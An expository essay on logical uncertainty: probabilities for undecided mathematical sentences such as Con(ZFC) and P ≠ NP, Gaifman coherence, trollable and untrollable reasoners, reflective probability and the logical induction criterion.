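One reason people believe that ZFC is consistent is that nobody has found a contradiction in it. The LessWrong user cousin_it objected that nobody has found a proof of Con(ZFC) in ZFC either. If our failure to refute Con(ZFC) supports it, why doesn't our failure to refute its negation support the negation just as much?

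The answer is that the two sentences make different predictions. ¬Con(ZFC) is a Σ1 sentence, so if it is true, a long enough search will find a contradiction. Suppose we start with a probability of 50% that ZFC is consistent, and think that if it is not, there was an 80% chance that someone would have found a contradiction by now. Finding none was certain if ZFC is consistent and had a 20% chance otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that ZFC is consistent is now

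(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

If ZFC is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem implies that it cannot prove Con(ZFC), whereas an inconsistent ZFC would prove every statement, including Con(ZFC). So the failure to find a proof of Con(ZFC) in ZFC is, if anything, evidence that ZFC is consistent. We should not count this separately from the failure to find a contradiction in ZFC, because the proof of the second theorem gives a mechanical way to turn any ZFC proof of Con(ZFC) into a contradiction.

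The 80% figure is the weak point in this calculation. Most mathematics needs only theories much weaker than ZFC, so a century of ordinary theorems hardly tests ZFC. The relevant evidence comes mainly from set theorists, who use its full strength. A proof of a contradiction might also be too long for anyone to find. The 50% we gave to inconsistency could consist of 40% for contradictions that people would have found by now and 10% for those with much longer proofs. The probability of consistency is still 83%, but the remaining 17% is all on contradictions with long proofs, so another century of similar work would barely reduce it.

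For a Π2 sentence, we can't even look for a counterexample in this way. P ≠ NP, for example, states that every fast program gets some instance of a certain problem wrong. If we run one program on a million instances and it makes no mistakes, it might still get the next one wrong. People nevertheless have definite opinions about such sentences. In the comments on *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at about 98%. For the claim that e + π is irrational, he suggests 99.99999%, so high that a proof would hardly increase it, since the proof might contain an unnoticed mistake.

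### Probabilities that respect logic

It is not obvious what rules such numbers should obey. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out what it would take for them to fit together perfectly. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent, relative to a theory T, if:

- P(A) = 1 whenever T proves A;
- P(A) = 0 whenever T refutes A;
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever T proves that A and B are not both true.

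If a theory T proves A → B, then a coherent probability assignment P must satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B). Such an assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of T.

Coherence is too much to ask of anyone with limited time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Most of us would give the claim a probability of 10% until we had looked it up.

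More time would not be enough either, because no program can compute a coherent assignment. Suppose one did. We could then build a test that answers "yes" if the computed probability of a sentence is above one half and "no" otherwise. Even with small errors, the test would answer "yes" for every theorem of T and "no" for every sentence that T refutes. Let D be a program that applies this test to the sentence "D prints 1".

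- If the test answers "yes", D prints 0. T can verify this, so T refutes the sentence, and the test should have answered "no".
- If the test answers "no", D prints 1. T can verify this too, so the test should have answered "yes".

A computable reasoner is therefore never coherent. But it can keep revising its probabilities so that they approach a coherent assignment, much as a trial-and-error machine approaches the right answer. In 2012 Abram Demski described a procedure for doing this, which repeatedly draws sentences at random and discards any that contradict the ones already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the procedure eventually keeps it.

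But a reasoner that learns from proofs can be manipulated by whoever chooses the proofs, as *All Mathematicians are Trollable* points out. Suppose that A and B each have a probability of one half and seem unrelated. A proof of A → B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, so the probability of A falls to 1/3 and that of B rises to 2/3. (Similarly, people who learn that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox may come to doubt the axiom.) Repeating this with a new B each time lowers the probability of A to 1/5, then 1/9, and so on.

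A troll can do this without lying, because if B is a theorem that the reasoner has not yet proved, A → B is true for any A. The troll can also raise A's probability by showing that many other sentences imply A.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that a large class of computable reasoners has this weakness. A follow-up, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, presents Sam Eisenstat's way to avoid it. Eisenstat uses Demski's random sequence of sentences, but discards a sentence only if simple truth-table reasoning shows that it conflicts with the earlier ones. The proofs the reasoner sees count as the start of the sequence. Unless truth tables already rule out A, the chance that the next sentence is A is at least A's chance in a single random draw, so A's probability never falls below that number. The same holds for not-A, so a troll cannot push A's probability arbitrarily close to 1 either.

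### The price of learning from examples

We would also like a reasoner to generalise. If a Π1 sentence is true, the probability the reasoner assigns to it should approach 1 as the reasoner checks more numbers. Gaifman proposed this condition too, and it sounds modest.

Will Sawin and Demski found in 2013 that if a computable reasoner comes to believe every true Π1 sentence, it will also come to disbelieve some true Π2 sentence. They assumed, in a report that MIRI released the following year, that the reasoner's probabilities converge and satisfy some plausible coherence conditions in the limit.

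We can see why with a sentence about the reasoner. Let Pₙ(A) be its probability for A on day n. By diagonalisation, there is a sentence D that is equivalent to

for every k ≥ 1 there is an n > k with Pₙ(D) < 1/k.

This is a Π2 sentence, because a program can compute Pₙ(D). It states, roughly, that the reasoner's probability for this sentence keeps falling to new lows.

1. Suppose that D is false. Then for some k, Pₙ(D) is at least 1/k on every day after day k.
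2. The statement that this happens is a true Π1 sentence, so the reasoner's probability for it approaches 1.
3. That statement implies not-D, so Pₙ(D) approaches 0. But by step 1 it stays at or above 1/k, which is a contradiction.
4. So D is true. Pₙ(D) therefore falls below 1/k for every k, and since it converges, it converges to 0.

The sentence is artificial, and nothing here suggests the reasoner would disbelieve the twin prime conjecture. But the argument does show that a computable reasoner with roughly coherent beliefs cannot both come to believe every true Π1 sentence and keep an open mind about every sentence that its axioms don't refute.

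### Can a reasoner know its own probabilities?

D refers to the reasoner's own probabilities, and a reasoner that plans ahead may need to think about these too. Tarski's theorem is discouraging here, since no language with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that probability does better. They add a symbol P to the language and require that, for every sentence A of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b,

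if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

So if one of the reasoner's probabilities lies strictly between two rational numbers, the reasoner is certain that it does. One version of the liar is a sentence G that is equivalent to P(G) < 0.5.

- If P(G) is below 0.5, the reasoner is certain of this, so it is certain of G, and P(G) is 1 after all.
- If P(G) is above 0.5, the reasoner is certain of that, so it is certain that G is false, and P(G) is 0.
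- So P(G) is exactly 0.5.

A reasoner that was certain of this last fact would conclude that G is false, and the paradox would return. But the scheme makes the reasoner certain only that P(G) is between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on, never of its exact value. The reasoner can therefore avoid the paradox by being 50% confident that P(G) is below 0.5 by an infinitesimal amount, meaning an amount smaller than every positive fraction.

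The proof that some P satisfies the whole scheme maps each coherent assignment to the set of coherent assignments that are right about it in this sense. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, and so is right about itself. The theorem does not show how to find such an assignment, and no program can compute any coherent assignment, including this one.

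The details are easy to get wrong. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a commenter noticed that one theorem, as first written, covered only sentences without the new symbol. This made the theorem trivial, because P could then take only the values 0 and 1. The proof did establish the stronger version, in which sentences like G rule out this solution.

### A market in sentences

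Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds on Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's argument that people's probabilities should never let a bookmaker sell them a set of bets that is bound to lose money. But a bookmaker can do this by knowing a single logical fact that you don't, so only someone who knows all of logic is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can make unlimited money from you.

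1. Each day, a slow process publishes a list of proved sentences. For example, the list for day n could contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n symbols.
2. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, and the time it takes may grow only as a polynomial in the number of the day.
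4. To value a trader's shares, consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the published list.
5. A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount under any of these labellings, but has no upper limit.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states this criterion more briefly.

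Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is on the list, every share is worth $1 under every labelling, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. It never risked more than the cost of the shares it bought before then.

The valuation in step 4 matters for independent sentences because shares in them never pay out. Suppose the price of Con(PA) is 20 cents and the price of its negation is 30 cents. A trader can buy ten shares in each for $5. Every labelling makes exactly one of the two sentences true, so together the shares are worth $10, even though PA will never settle which ones have value. If the prices stay like this, the trader can repeat the purchase and exploit the market. Traders can therefore force the prices of undecided sentences to be consistent with one another without knowing anything about the sentences.

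The amount a trader buys or sells must also vary continuously with the prices. A sentence might, for example, be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, there would be no price at which it did nothing. With a continuous strategy, there is such a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells.

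This is also how Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor. For any single trader, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that on each day n there are prices at which its trades gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. A program can find such prices by trying rational numbers one after another. The trader's total gain is then less than $1. The program handles all traders at once by limiting each one's losses with a budget and combining them into one large trader, with less and less weight on those later in the list. If any trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, and the prices prevent that. The construction works for every theory whose axioms a program can list.

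### What a logical inductor learns

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that a trader could exploit any inductor that lacked the desired property.

The price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Similar traders force the limiting prices to satisfy Gaifman's conditions, so the inductor approaches coherence without reaching it at any finite time.

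If a sentence is independent, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of a sentence A approached 0, but the axioms did not refute A. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but would own more and more shares. Since A might still be true, there would be no limit on what these shares might be worth, so the trader would exploit the market.

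The inductor also learns patterns long before the proofs are found. If a program can quickly write down a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs are enormously long. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. Where the best available pattern is statistical, the inductor's prices come to match the frequencies. If no efficient method can predict very late digits of π, the inductor eventually gives each claim that such a digit is a 7 a probability of about 10%.

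For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1, because PA can prove each of these statements by a finite calculation. An inductor based on PA learns the same about ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. A reasoner could do as well on these statements by assuming that every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If a program can quickly write down a list of inconsistent theories, the inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have been found by then.

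Yet Con(PA) is independent of PA, so its probability never approaches 1, and no theorem guarantees that it becomes high. The published proofs do not rule out the models of PA + ¬Con(PA), in which a nonstandard number codes a "contradiction". Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that the inductor cannot come to believe every true Π1 sentence, because it is computable, approaches coherence and gives a positive limiting probability to every sentence that PA does not refute.

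This is less reasonable than it sounds if we are sure we mean the standard numbers. In the Bayesian calculation about ZFC, the possible contradictions have lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the probability of one longer than n shrinks to 0 as n grows. A long enough search that found no contradiction would therefore make us practically certain of Con(ZFC). In the limit, an inductor over PA gives a positive probability to a contradiction in PA of some length, even though its probabilities for the individual standard lengths sum to 0.

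The rule it breaks is usually called countable additivity, which says that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities should be the sum of their separate probabilities. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* argues that reasoners with limited resources should obey this rule, because on a broad class of spaces no program can compute probabilities that are only finitely additive. That theorem does not refute logical induction, since no program can compute its limiting prices either. The limit also obeys the rule when treated as a probability distribution over all models of PA, including nonstandard ones. The disagreement is about whether the nonstandard models should get any probability.

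Uncertainty about Con(PA) makes little difference for most purposes. A logical inductor that has run for long enough will correctly predict that a search for a contradiction in PA will fail, for any search length we can compute. Its uncertainty about Con(PA) matters only if a decision depends on what happens over an infinite time.

### Trusting one's future beliefs

A theory cannot in general prove that its own theorems are true, which is the source of the Löbian obstacle. Logical inductors achieve a weaker kind of self-trust. If we ask an inductor how likely A is, assuming that it will later assign A a probability above 95%, its answer will in the long run be at least about 95%, even if it currently assigns A a low probability. An inductor also never expects its probabilities to move in a particular direction, because if it expected to be more confident in A next month, it would already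 be more confident now.

This trust has sensible exceptions. Let A be the sentence "tomorrow's price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If tomorrow's price will be 50 cents or more, A is false, so a reasoner should not defer to that price. The theorem avoids such cases by replacing the sharp condition "above 95%" with one that phases in gradually. For paradoxical sentences like A, the price on the day in question settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. This works much like the infinitesimal error in Christiano and colleagues' scheme, except that a program can carry it out.

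It is premature to call this a solution to the Löbian obstacle, because an inductor has beliefs but does not choose actions. Trusting one's later beliefs differs from trusting a successor to act well, the problem Demski and colleagues took up in 2025.

### Why nobody uses one

No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long we have to wait for its price to get close to $1 and stay there. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence A and any margin, such as one cent, a day after which A's price always stays within that margin of $1 if A is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. We would run two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of A. The other tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the calculated one when A's price is outside the margin. If A is a theorem, the first search finds a proof. If not,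 A's price converges to something below $1, so the second search succeeds.

The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any particular day. If we took a logical inductor and set every price to zero on day 23, it would still meet the definition. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to rely on one, since every decision happens on a particular day.

There are other gaps:

- The algorithm is hopelessly slow, because it gradually takes account of every efficient trader and finds prices by brute force.
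- Nobody can tell it to concentrate on one question. A mathematician who cares about Goldbach's conjecture can work on related problems, but the algorithm has no way of deciding what to think about.
- It has no guaranteed good answers about what would follow if a theorem were false. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves that are not "modular". Since the proof, every statement follows from its falsity in ordinary logic. An inductor probably has reasonable opinions of this kind before a proof appears, but there is no theorem to say so.

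Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is also impractical but resembles useful methods that combine the predictions of many experts. They leave open the empirical question of whether a version that needs less computation and has a limited set of traders would work well.

In real markets, bets on mathematical problems such as P versus NP are usually about whether someone will settle the problem by a certain date, which anyone can observe. An ordinary bet on P ≠ NP itself might never pay out, and if the sentence is independent of the axioms the bettors accept, no proof from those axioms can decide who won. The inductor's market works without a payout only because it is imaginary, and its traders can count the possible value of their shares as wealth.

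### A probability, an axiom, or neither

A reasoner can respond to a statement its axioms do not settle by giving it a probability, by adopting it or its negation as an axiom, or by denying that there is a truth to know. The first two responses can be combined. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor over PA on Con(PA) gives a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA). So a reasoner can remain uncertain about an axiom and still work out what to believe if the axiom is true. But this works equally well for ¬Con(PA), so it doesn't help the reasoner choose between them.

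For Π1 sentences such as Con(ZFC), it seems reasonable to start with a probability and adopt the sentence as an axiom once the probability is high enough for the purpose. A mistake would be serious, but a long enough search would find a contradiction, because ZFC refutes every false Π1 sentence. A false Σ1 axiom is much worse because it may never lead to a contradiction. For both kinds of sentence, it is hard to defend the view that there is no truth to know. Con(ZFC) states that a particular program will never halt, and even someone who thinks of sets as a useful fiction presumably expects the program either to halt or not.

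Π2 sentences require more caution. A false one may be consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts, so the reasoner may never discover the mistake. Computer scientists usually state results that assume P ≠ NP in the form "if P ≠ NP, then ...". A machine could do the same and attach a probability to the assumption when it has to act. A later proof or refutation would then affect only the results that depended on the assumption.

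A logical inductor over ZFC would settle on some probability for the continuum hypothesis, but it is hard to say what that probability would mean. No calculation bears on the hypothesis, and the informal evidence is difficult to weigh. For example, Chris Freiling argued in 1986 that the hypothesis is false by imagining two darts thrown at the real numbers between 0 and 1. If the hypothesis is true, we can order these numbers so that each has only countably many before it. A countable set has measure zero, so the second dart will almost certainly not hit a number that comes before the first dart's number. By symmetry, the first dart will almost certainly not hit a number that comes before the second's. But unless both darts hit the same number, one number must come before the other. The usual reply is that the set of pairs whose first number comes before the second is not measurable, so the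 appeal to symmetry does not make sense. Someone who already accepts the axiom of choice, with its many non-measurable sets, has little reason to accept Freiling's argument.

Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems about the natural numbers, because Gödel's constructible sets and Cohen's forcing both leave the natural numbers unchanged. A reasoner that cares only about what programs will do therefore does not need to assign the hypothesis a probability, but it cannot treat Con(ZFC) the same way.
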